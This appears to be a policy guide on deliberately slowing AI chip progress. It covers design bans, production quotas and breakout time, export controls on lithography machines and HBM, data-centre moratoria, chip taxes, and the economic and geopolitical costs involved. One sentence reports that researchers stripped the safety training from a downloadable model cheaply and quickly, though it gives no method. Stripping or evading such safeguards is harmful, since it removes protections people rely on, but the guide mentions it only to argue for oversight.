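Bostrom saw one advantage in fast hardware. A faster transition makes it more likely that a single decision-maker, which he called a singleton, ends up in control, and he thought this could prevent dangerous competition. People who fear concentrated power would consider the same outcome a disadvantage.

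The guide includes objections from a reader, Kenzi Amodei, one of which challenges Bostrom's judgement that the risks of waiting are low compared with the risk from AI itself. Amodei points to the "Great Filter", the idea that something must usually stop life from spreading through space, since astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and no sign of other civilisations. Runaway AI is a poor candidate for the filter, because it would presumably spread visibly too. If the filter lies in humanity's future, other dangers are larger than they seem, and a delay exposes people to them for longer. The argument is much weaker if the filter lies in the past, such as at the origin of life.

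Amodei also disputes Bostrom's view that hardware is already good enough for most of the uses that help people communicate and deliberate, arguing that people could have said the same of machines in the 1800s or computers in the 1960s and would have been wrong.

Bostrom gave the strongest reason for speed. He reached his conclusion from what he called the impersonal perspective, which counts the interests of everyone who might ever live. On a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, delay does serious harm, because many people alive today will die in the coming decades and advanced technology might save some of them. According to the guide, people who hold this view should become cautious again once very long lives become realistic, because they would then have much more to lose in a catastrophe.

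Suppose 1% of people die each year and powerful AI would have saved them all. In the estimate above, a freeze on chip design added a delay of at most about two years. A delay that long would mean about 2% of people now alive died before AI could save them. On the person-affecting view, the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about two percentage points.

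## Ways to slow chip progress on purpose

Governments could also slow chip progress directly, without waiting for a training limit to shrink research budgets. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said he would want a pause to cover work on more capable AI, new algorithms, and production of more of the chips most useful for large training runs, such as the H100. Several later proposals also include hardware, and their measures differ in what they affect first and how soon.

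| Tool | What it changes first | When the effect starts | Who could enforce it | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on designing better AI chips | speed per chip | 1 to 2 years | regulators watching a few design companies | improving chips sold for games |
| Yearly production quota | flow of new chips | about 4 months | inspectors at factories | making each chip faster, if the quota counts chips |
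| Limits on lithography machines | flow of chips in later years | 1 to 3 years | the Netherlands, or the US through its export rules | stockpiles and older machines |
| Limits on HBM | flow of new chips | months | South Korea and the US | ordinary memory |
| Limits on data centres | installed stock | after current building projects finish | local, state and national governments | building elsewhere |
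| Tax on chips | flow, through the price | at once | tax and customs offices | buying abroad, chips made for in-house use |

### Bans on designing better chips

Article VIII of the draft treaty published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict two kinds of hardware research: "Advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and "Design of more performant or more efficient AI chips". An international body would classify each project as Controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or Banned, which no country could fund, host, teach or publish.

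MIRI's later agreement, by Scher and colleagues, keeps both hardware clauses word for word but narrows the software clauses to methods that would "significantly" raise abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed. It also adds an opening condition that limits the whole article to research that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. A chip company might argue that a slightly better chip does neither. The commentary weakens that argument by describing the article as a ban on designing better AI chips.

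Neither text settles whether better chips would be banned or only controlled. If chip design were controlled, Nvidia could finish its next generation as long as inspectors saw the work, and hardware progress might hardly slow. If it were banned, Nvidia would have to abandon even a nearly complete design, and buyers would notice a year or two later, when the new generation failed to arrive. A cut in research budgets would take longer to have an effect, because companies would finish the designs they had already started.

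Scher and colleagues count about 900,000 employees at ten large chip companies, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. They suggest monitoring the companies instead of the people, since a small group could hardly make an advanced chip alone. American law already gives the government some of the necessary powers. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can order inventors not to publish or even use their own inventions, and they have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. It is unclear how far the government can keep privately developed knowledge secret. In 1979 it tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

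The clause on fabrication would be the hardest to apply, because phones and PCs need the same manufacturing processes as AI chips. Banning new processes would stop phones from improving too. Governments could avoid this by banning only the design of better AI chips. This would still keep new processes out of AI chips, because moving an old chip to a new process makes it more efficient, which would count as a better design. But the new processes would be ready to use in AI chips as soon as the ban ended, or sooner by anyone who broke it.

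### Production quotas and breakout time

The book's treaty lets factories keep making AI chips under monitoring. Inspectors would track the chips from the time their memory and processors are made until they are installed, and production would stop wherever tracking was impossible. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, governments could ban all production of new AI chips if they could not feasibly monitor chips and prevent smuggling. They would then lose the useful work those chips could have done.

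MIRI's agreement adds an option to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". It is meant to protect breakout time, the time a state that leaves the agreement would need to build dangerous AI.

A rough calculation shows how short breakout time could be. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, an opinion piece against such moratoria, gives America's share of the AI computing added since 2022 as 72% and China's as about 10%. If these shares hold for the whole stock, and every chip could work on one training run at 40% utilisation, the times would be:

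| Country leaving the agreement | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP | Time to reach 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.5 million | 2.5 days | 25 days |
| China | 1.6 million | 18 days | 6 months |

The real times would be much longer, because the chips are spread over many sites and some would have to keep serving customers. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need. But breakout time shrinks in proportion as the chip stock grows. If China's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, its breakout time would fall from six months to 12 days after three years. A quota that allowed only replacements for worn-out chips would keep it at six months.

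So a quota could stop breakout time from shrinking, but could lengthen it only if factories added less computing power than was lost from old chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain could raise breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against this because they think inspections and a credible threat of enforcement would be enough, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

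The clause on quotas does not specify whether to count chips or computing power. If it counted chips, every designer would want to make each one as fast as possible, and the quota would encourage the hardware progress it was meant to contain. Replacing each H100 with a B200 would increase computing power 2.5-fold. A quota in H100-equivalents would avoid this, but designers would still gain from chips that used less electricity, and such chips are easier to hide.

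Both the United States and China would also have to agree to any quota, because the agreement's Executive Council acts only by consensus. Either country could keep production unlimited by refusing.

#### A full halt

Knaan Harpaz (2026), in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, proposes a complete halt to making and selling "new AI accelerators destined for datacenter training clusters". Harpaz argues that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models by three to fifteen months, and that if dangerous models will soon be public whatever the leading labs do, the remaining option is to limit the hardware for training them. Researchers removed the safety training from one downloadable model, Llama 3 70B, in under an hour for less than $2.50. Chip factories are much harder to hide than code, since a leading one costs over $20 billion and takes years to build.

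A halt on chips destined for AI training would be hard to enforce because companies use the same chips for training and inference, so regulators would have to know what each buyer planned to do. Knaan Harpaz also argues that no one can verify limits on training runs. If that is true, no one can check that a cluster sold for inference is used only for inference, and the halt would have to cover all data-centre AI chips. Knaan Harpaz already expects a halt to cost trillions of dollars, with losses in weather modelling, medical imaging and other fields that use the same chips, and this wider halt would cost much more.

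A halt would affect new chips quickly, because a finished design takes only about four months to manufacture. Existing clusters would keep running. Knaan Harpaz accepts that they might be enough for a dangerous training run, and that better algorithms or longer inference could make the halt irrelevant. Governments would lift the halt in steps to reduce the jump when it ends.

### Lithography machines and memory

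Knaan Harpaz would enforce the halt through agreements with chip factories and export controls on EUV lithography machines. TSMC already owns many of these machines and could keep making chips on them, so the export controls would only stop its capacity from growing, starting a year or two later.

Under MIRI's agreement, members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but sales of the machines that make them would need approval from both the United States and China. Either country could therefore block new machines for the other's factories. This may well slow production more than the quota clause would, because one country could block a machine sale alone, but both would have to agree to a quota.

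#### The Chinese precedent

China has been cut off from the best chipmaking machines for years, and its response shows how companies could get around a wider control. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers then bought the previous type, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, spending more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They can draw finer features with these machines by exposing each wafer several times, which is how Huawei gets its Ascend AI chips.

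Without EUV machines, Chinese companies make chips that are slow and expensive. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* puts the share of usable chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, so a factory needs twice as many wafers for the same output. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese companies can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. The ban on EUV machines therefore capped the speed of Chinese chips, but companies could still raise output by buying more DUV machines. By one estimate, China has 340 or more of these, over twice as many as at the end of 2023.

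The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would restrict most of the remaining DUV sales. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days, extendable by 90, to adopt matching rules. After that, the United States could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines already in Chinese factories.

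A ban on servicing chipmaking machines would have a faster effect than a ban on selling new ones. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a sales ban would not affect them for some time. Without maintenance, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). But Chinese companies might respond by taking the machines apart and copying them. Chinese toolmakers already have over a quarter of their home market, up from less than a tenth in 2021.

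Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that in November the chairs of three House committees asked Congress to put the MATCH Act and three other export-control bills into the annual defence bill. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said during a visit to Beijing that his government wanted to make sure the act did not pass. As of early December, Congress had not decided. The act targets China and would not slow TSMC or Nvidia. It is relevant to a worldwide slowdown as a test of whether governments can control chipmaking tools at all.

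#### Memory

HBM may be a better target than lithography for a worldwide limit. Nearly all of it goes into AI chips, so a cap on output would hardly affect phones or cars. It would also reduce the number of new AI chips within months, once designers had used up their stocks of memory. MIRI's commentary lists HBM among the first things for inspectors to monitor, though neither treaty proposes a separate cap on it. Designers could respond by using ordinary memory. The chips would still work, but they would be less useful because they would spend more time waiting for data.

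### Limits on data centres

Limits on data centres are the only one of these tools that American governments have started to use at home, though mostly to protect electricity bills, water and neighbourhoods. The main statewide and local measures are these:

- New York's legislature voted for a 12-month freeze on data-centre permits in June, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. In July Governor Kathy Hochul paused new "hyperscale" centres, the largest kind, by executive order. By December a stricter law was on its way to Hochul's desk, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026).
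- Texas stopped approving grid connections for data centres of 75 MW or more in August, and stopped issuing environmental permits for data centres in September. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa wants a formal moratorium.
- New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised a pause on the first day in office. Legislators are considering one of 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).
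- At least 18 cities and towns in Colorado have moratoria, and a legislator is drafting a state bill, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026).

These limits affect the stock of installed chips, and only gradually. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, expects local measures to leave most existing projects unaffected, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. Lacalle estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of American projects in the first half of 2026, compared with $690 billion to $725 billion of AI investment expected for the whole year. Some of those projects will only be delayed, and developers can move others to another state or country.

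A limit on electricity or building sites may even encourage faster chips. By the earlier figures, a 75 MW site could run about 75,000 H100s, or the equivalent of 300,000 if chips became four times as efficient. Companies that could not get more power would pay extra for efficient chips, which would give designers more reason to develop them.

#### The federal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would forbid building new AI data centres and upgrading existing ones until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The bill doesn't define upgrading, but if the word covers new server racks, owners could not replace old chips with better ones.

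The Senate bill also avoids defining an AI chip. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. Connected sites with the same owner count as one, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a large campus into small buildings. The Energy Department could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and withhold later permits. An owner might try to hide a site's electricity use by generating power there, but fuel deliveries could reveal it. According to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, 10,000 advanced chips running on diesel would need about one tanker of fuel a day.

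The export section could have the largest effect on chipmakers. It would ban sales of chips for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, would have such laws at first, so American companies could neither install new AI chips at home nor sell them to most of the world. For Nvidia, that would be close to the halt in AI chip sales described earlier. But American rules might not cover every chip made abroad, and Chinese chipmakers could sell to the countries Nvidia had to leave.

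Like the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill is still in committee and will probably lapse in January. Support has grown since the midterm elections. On 17 November, a group of House Democrats, including some newly elected members, called for its passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

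### Taxes

None of these treaties and bills would tax chips to slow their progress. A tax would reduce the number of chips buyers can afford, but it would set price-performance back only once. At today's growth of 49% a year, a tax that doubled the price of chips would set buyers back about 21 months, and growth would then continue at the same rate. To reduce the growth that buyers see to 22% a year, as a halt to AI chip sales might, governments would have to raise the tax every year, to about 170% after five years. Progress in the chips themselves would slow only if designers' revenue fell enough for them to cut research.

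The closest existing example is the American government's charge of a quarter of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales to China. If Nvidia passed the full cost on, the price would rise by a third, offsetting almost nine months of hardware progress. Nvidia could instead accept a lower margin and leave buyers unaffected.

The design of a tax would matter, as it does for quotas. A fixed charge per chip would favour faster chips, while a charge on computing power would not. A sales tax would also miss the TPUs that Google uses itself, so governments would have to collect the tax at the factory or at customs.

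American states have mostly done the opposite by offering tax breaks for data centres, though they are losing interest. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 11% of recent bills on data centres would create or increase incentives, compared with 32% in an earlier set. Arizona suspended its tax exemptions for three years. Officials approved 107 applications before the suspension started, according to state attorney general Kris Mayes, quoted in Boan's *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*. A chip tax announced in advance could cause a similar rush, as the threat of controls did with lithography machines in China.

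### A few suppliers and a blurred product

Most of these tools rely on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and perhaps only two or three of its plants run the process behind most AI chips. According to the book, even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain. A few teams of inspectors could therefore watch most of the world's production, and a government that refused to cooperate could not quickly replace that production.

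Because chipmaking is concentrated, a few governments could also block a worldwide halt by refusing to take part. The Dutch resisted the MATCH Act, which affects sales to only one country, and a worldwide halt would require them to restrict far more of ASML's business. Taiwan's position is even more awkward, because most AI chips come from there and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows international inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the inspecting agency.

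Companies could also act as enforcers. In an October interview, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was asked whether Nvidia would stop supplying a customer that developed unsafe AI. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*). He added that Nvidia would talk to the customer first, that Nvidia's technology is "general-purpose", and that current fears about AI are excessive.

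Nvidia may already have a way to cut off customers whose AI is dangerous. Smartmania's *Šéf Nvidie by zavřel kohoutek zákazníkům s nebezpečnou AI*, a Czech article, cites a July report in the Financial Times that Nvidia had introduced a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan to keep chips from reaching China. More than half of its existing customers there reportedly failed the first round. But checking where chips go is easier than judging whether a customer's AI is safe, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no criteria for judging safety. A buyer that Nvidia refused could also rent its chips from a cloud company.

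#### What counts as an AI chip

Rules on chips need to define which chips they cover. In the commentary on MIRI's agreement, the notes on production say AI chips are "easily differentiated" from phone chips because they have large amounts of HBM and special circuits for multiplying matrices, while the notes on definitions say no "bright line" separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Both can be true. An inspector could easily recognise an H100 today, but a designer who knew the rule could build a chip that fell just outside it, as Nvidia did when it made the H20 to meet American export limits.

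For monitoring, MIRI counts the total computing power of a cluster, whatever chips are in it, so it doesn't have to classify them. That doesn't work for a design ban or a production quota, because regulators would have to classify a chip before anyone installed it. They could limit each chip's speed and memory, but a low limit would catch gaming cards and a high one would let evaders combine many permitted chips.

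Regulators could also change which research is restricted as chip designs changed. Under MIRI's agreement, the head of the technical body could do this immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would expire after 30 days unless approved by the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A designer looking for a loophole would therefore risk losing the whole investment in a new chip. Companies that make chips for phones, games and cars would face the same risk, even if they had no interest in AI.

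## Who would pay for slower chips, and who would gain

AI companies share factories, lenders and suppliers with much of the rest of the economy, so slower chip progress would affect many people outside the AI industry. Phone buyers and scientists would bear some of the losses, while governments and homebuyers might borrow more cheaply. The effect on each country would depend on how advanced its chipmakers are and whether its rivals also slowed down.

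### Phones, servers and science

A leading-edge factory costs its owner almost as much when half its machines stand idle as when they all run. Suppose a factory costs $20 billion, spread over five years at $4 billion a year. At full capacity it makes 300,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a year. AI chips bring in about half of leading-edge revenue, so a halt to AI chip sales might cut the factory's output to 150,000 wafers a year.

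| | With AI customers | Without AI customers |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Fixed cost a year | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Fixed cost per wafer | $13,300 | $26,700 |
| Fixed cost per phone processor | $33 | $67 |

The last row assumes 400 working processors per wafer, each about the size of the one in a recent Huawei phone. Server processors can use several times as much silicon, so their cost would rise several times as much. Milder rules would have a small effect. A ban on all R&D computing at the five largest labs would remove at most an eighth of leading-edge demand, which would add less than $5 to the cost of each phone processor.

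TSMC might not charge its remaining customers more at first. It has already paid for the machines, so it would do better to sell wafers cheaply than to leave the factory idle. Its profits would fall instead. In a small example of this, its gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026. Market Business News reports that the company mainly blamed the early expansion of 2-nanometre production, which brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue.

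Over several years, TSMC could build fewer factories and keep them full, but it could not cut the cost of developing a new process in the same way. With half as many leading-edge wafers over which to spread research spending that has averaged about $6 billion a year, it would have to charge more for each one, accept lower profits or introduce new processes less often.

Phone makers would struggle to make up the difference, because they paid TSMC no more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Their share of its revenue fell from 30% to 21% over that year, according to Dünya's *TSMC kârda rekor kırdı*.

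Buyers of phones and PCs might gain for a year or two, though. They now compete with AI companies for memory and factory space, and a limit that reduced AI orders would ease that pressure. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that American prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after decades of decline.

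Scientists who run their work on AI chips would lose more. If a weather service replaces its computers every five years on a fixed budget, and price-performance grows 49% a year, each new machine is 7.3 times as powerful as the last. At 22% a year, the research model's rate for a halt to AI chip sales, each is only 2.7 times as powerful. Scientists whose calculations need high-precision numbers would lose less, because they have gained little from the move to 4-bit arithmetic.

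### The lasting cost of slower computing

The largest estimates of what chips are worth are a poor guide to the cost of slower progress. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, credits chips with enabling more than $7 trillion of economic activity a year, about 7% of the world total. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, in the first year, and would severely cut the supply of processors. These figures concern having chips at all, but if progress slowed, existing chips would keep working and most factories would keep running.

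Prices give a more useful estimate. If price-performance grew 22% a year instead of 49%, a given amount of computing would cost 1.8 times as much after three years as it otherwise would. Buyers who still spent $196 billion a year, as they did in 2025, would get computing that would have cost $108 billion with the faster growth. They would lose $88 billion a year, or 0.08% of world output. If spending had kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would have reached about $960 billion, and the loss would be $430 billion, or 0.4% of world output.

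Both figures are probably too low, since people would buy more computing if it were cheaper. They also leave out the value of the better AI that faster chips would have made possible. That value could be far larger than everything else in the calculation, or negative if the AI were dangerous, so people who disagree about a training limit would also disagree about this value.

The loss would grow as long as progress stayed slow. After five years, computing would cost 2.7 times as much as on the old trend.

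### A slump in investment

A sudden fall in AI investment would damage the economy sooner. 余's *AI拉動效應放緩 第3季對美國GDP貢獻度創今年最低* cites Barron's calculations that AI-related spending, including software, supplied 37% of American growth in the first nine months of 2025. By the same account, annual growth of 2.1% would have been about 1.5% without that spending, which implies a share closer to 30%. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates a smaller contribution, 0.4 percentage points, for all of 2025.

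Estimates depend partly on how they treat imports. When an American company buys a server from abroad, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites analysts who found that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. That subtraction mostly cancels the same equipment's contribution to investment. A fall in chip orders would therefore reduce American output by less than it reduced American investment, and Taiwan and South Korea would lose more output.

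Slower chip progress could also reduce consumption by lowering share prices. The National Memo notes that Americans' total pay rose only 0.6% after inflation over the past year, while consumption grew at a 3.8% rate in the third quarter, and suggests that wealthier households may be spending their stock market gains. *We need a hardware moratorium now* puts the value of large American companies with medium or high exposure to AI at around $20 trillion. If those companies' shares fell by a fifth, and people cut their yearly spending by three cents for each dollar they lost, consumption would fall by $120 billion, or about 0.4% of American output.

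A fall of that size has already happened once. Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in one week in November 2026, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, which covers a Bank of England report on financial stability. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank saw no major effect on wider markets. Investors could not expect the same recovery if a law had removed the demand for chips.

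#### Debt

Borrowing could turn a fall in share prices into a wider financial problem. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026) reports that technology companies borrowed about $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with almost nothing in 2024, and that Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion in 2027. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, have taken on more than $4 trillion of AI-related commitments, including off-balance-sheet leases and guarantees. The Bank warned that these commitments could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell. A training limit might well lower those expectations.

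The International Monetary Fund worries about companies that finance their own customers. If a chip designer invests in a developer that buys its chips, a slump reduces its sales and the value of its investment at the same time. The fund calls this "wrong-way risk", as quoted in Common Dreams' *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending*.

John Lloyd of the investment firm Janus Henderson argues in City AM's *Big Tech's AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* (2026) that the biggest cloud companies could probably repay their debts even after a slump, because they earn so much from other businesses. He still expects their shares would fall. Smaller companies look much weaker. In October, yields on the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose towards 15%, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Falls Again as AI Chip Sell-Off Deepens*.

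#### Paper losses and real ones

Much of the financial loss would happen once. Nvidia was worth about $5.2 trillion in October. If investors expected it to earn half as much in future, they might cut its value by $2.6 trillion, but its engineers and chip designs would still exist. A recession would also reduce real income, because people and factories would stand idle until other work replaced the lost orders. Knaan Harpaz, who wrote the moratorium proposal, expects a "severe correction and likely recession" and considers it survivable.

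Central banks could reduce the economic damage by cutting interest rates. Morningstar, which already projects a slowdown in AI investment for 2027, sees monetary policy as the main way to steady the economy. But American consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September, so the Federal Reserve might hesitate to cut rates far.

Waiting to limit AI training could make a slump worse, since companies are taking on more debt each year on the assumption that AI will keep improving. Knaan Harpaz argues that stopping in 2023 would have cost only tens of billions of dollars in venture capital. A reader replied that it isn't obvious how fast the cost is rising. Barnett thinks a limit will become politically harder as people come to depend on AI, which is one reason he wants it to leave existing services running.

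### What people would gain

Buyers outside the AI industry would benefit soonest. The Bank of England thinks AI borrowing may be large enough to push up interest rates around the world, raising costs for governments, households and other companies. American businesses also report that they can't find construction workers, and investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. If AI companies built less, other builders could hire the workers and borrow the money that AI companies use now.

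Lower electricity demand is a less certain benefit. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves 32% a year, demand will reach nearly 70 gigawatts after three years. If chips stopped improving but companies kept increasing their spending 1.7-fold a year, demand would reach about 50 gigawatts in the same period. That is over a quarter less electricity, for less than a third of the computing. The saving would come entirely from doing fewer calculations, since each one would use more electricity than on the old trend.

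Owners could also use their chips for longer. An H100 costs about $31,000. After three years of 49% annual growth in price-performance, a buyer could get the same computing speed from new chips for $9,400. At 22% growth, it would cost $17,100. The older chip would lose about $4,600 of its value each year instead of $7,200. Lenders who accept chips as security would benefit, and Business Report's *How AI's $3 trillion build-out Is rewriting the rules of debt markets* lists rapid obsolescence among their risks. These values assume that demand for computing holds up. If a limit left many chips idle, their price could fall by more than slower obsolescence would raise it.

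Programmers would have time to make better use of the hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running AI models and 9,228 with another. That nearly fivefold gain equals about four years of hardware progress at today's rate. Such gains are limited, but they suggest that many buyers could get more from chips they already own.

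### One country or two

The United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips made in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and had risen to 78% by the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which uses Epoch AI's data.

These figures are based on where chips are located. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own a smaller share, just over 5% at the end of 2025. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, roughly a third of China's computing power, but the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

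A training limit that only the United States followed would waste much of this lead. American developers could not use their chips for runs above the limit, while China already has enough chips to train a 10^27 FLOP model in under three weeks if it could use them all together. American chip sales would fall too. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models American chip companies losing the whole Chinese market, and assumes that companies elsewhere, including in China, could pick up the sales. A halt to American AI chips would give those companies a far larger opportunity.

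#### How far Huawei could catch up

Huawei's best chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 2 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300, an improved B200, performs 13.5 quadrillion, and Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, about 35 quadrillion. Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, reaching 8 quadrillion with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. The table shows how different freezes would affect the gap between the two companies' chips by then if Huawei kept to that plan.

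| Rule | Nvidia's best chip | Huawei's best chip, late 2028 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop after Rubin | 35 | 2 | 17.5x |
| Both stop at the B300 | 13.5 | 2 | 6.8x |
| Only the United States stops, after Rubin | 35 | 8 | 4.4x |
| Only the United States stops, at the B300 | 13.5 | 8 | 1.7x |

A treaty could also set a common speed ceiling instead of freezing each country's designs. If the ceiling were the B300's speed, Huawei could keep improving until it reached that speed, and the gap would narrow to 1.7x, as it would if only the United States stopped. American negotiators would therefore prefer a freeze, while Chinese negotiators would prefer a ceiling.

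Huawei would still make far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects it to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. Much of Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. With only Chinese-made memory, it could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, or between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output. So if the United States alone froze its chip designs and output at the 2026 level, Huawei might come close to matching Nvidia's output by about 2030.

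Huawei could get there sooner if American companies stopped buying HBM. Those companies and their suppliers take nearly all of the world's supply, so Samsung and SK Hynix would have a strong reason to press for permission to sell it to China. Chinese developers would also spend those years improving Huawei's software, which is still a serious weakness. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

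#### Would China want a joint freeze?

Knaan Harpaz thinks China should welcome a joint freeze because a country that is losing a race gains by stopping it while the gap is still manageable. Epoch AI's forecasts support this only in part. A freeze on production at 2026 levels would leave Nvidia making about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. Without a freeze, the ratio would be about 100 in 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory. Huawei's position could improve after that, because it plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which would let it add transistors without the advanced lithography machines it can't buy.

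A Chinese leader might prefer waiting if they trusted that plan, or a freeze if they doubted it. Waiting looks riskier for China because Nvidia also expects to ship stacked chips in 2028, on a better process. But a freeze would require China's leaders to accept a very large disadvantage for as long as the treaty lasted.

China also depends more on foreign chips in the rest of its economy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, so broad restrictions on chipmaking would probably hurt it more.

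### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Taiwan has the most to lose from a halt. AI-related goods made up 15% of world trade in 2025, or $3.8 trillion, and Taiwan sold 12% of them, or more than $450 billion, according to a report by the insurer Allianz Trade covered in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. The category includes ordinary computers and chips, so a halt to AI chips would affect only part of it. China sold 18%, so it would lose export income as well as computing power.

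Taiwan's security might suffer too. One reason for other countries to defend the island is that they need its chips, and that reason would weaken if TSMC stopped improving its processes while Chinese factories caught up. A joint freeze would protect TSMC's lead better than one that only the United States and its allies followed, though Taiwan would have to trust a treaty written largely by Washington and Beijing.

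South Korea depends heavily on memory chips, and nearly all HBM goes into AI chips. When Samsung and SK Hynix shares fell sharply on 15 October, the country's main share index, the Kospi, dropped more than 7% and trading was automatically paused. Memory makers could move some production to ordinary memory, which phone and PC makers need, but they would earn much less from it.

The Netherlands would lose sales of ASML's machines because chipmakers would buy fewer new ones, though they would keep paying ASML to service those they already own. TSMC alone spent $40.6 billion on factories and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, and 13 of the 20 factories it is building are in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). ASML's customers in China would probably turn to local suppliers if the freeze did not bind them.

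The three governments would pay much of the cost of slowing chips but have little influence over the AI companies that prompted the slowdown. They could refuse to cooperate, so a treaty would probably have to compensate them.

### Companies that already own large clusters

A halt to new chips would favour companies that already own many. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. If they bought no chips for a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, their share would fall to 28%. Under a halt, they would keep their 71% without spending more.

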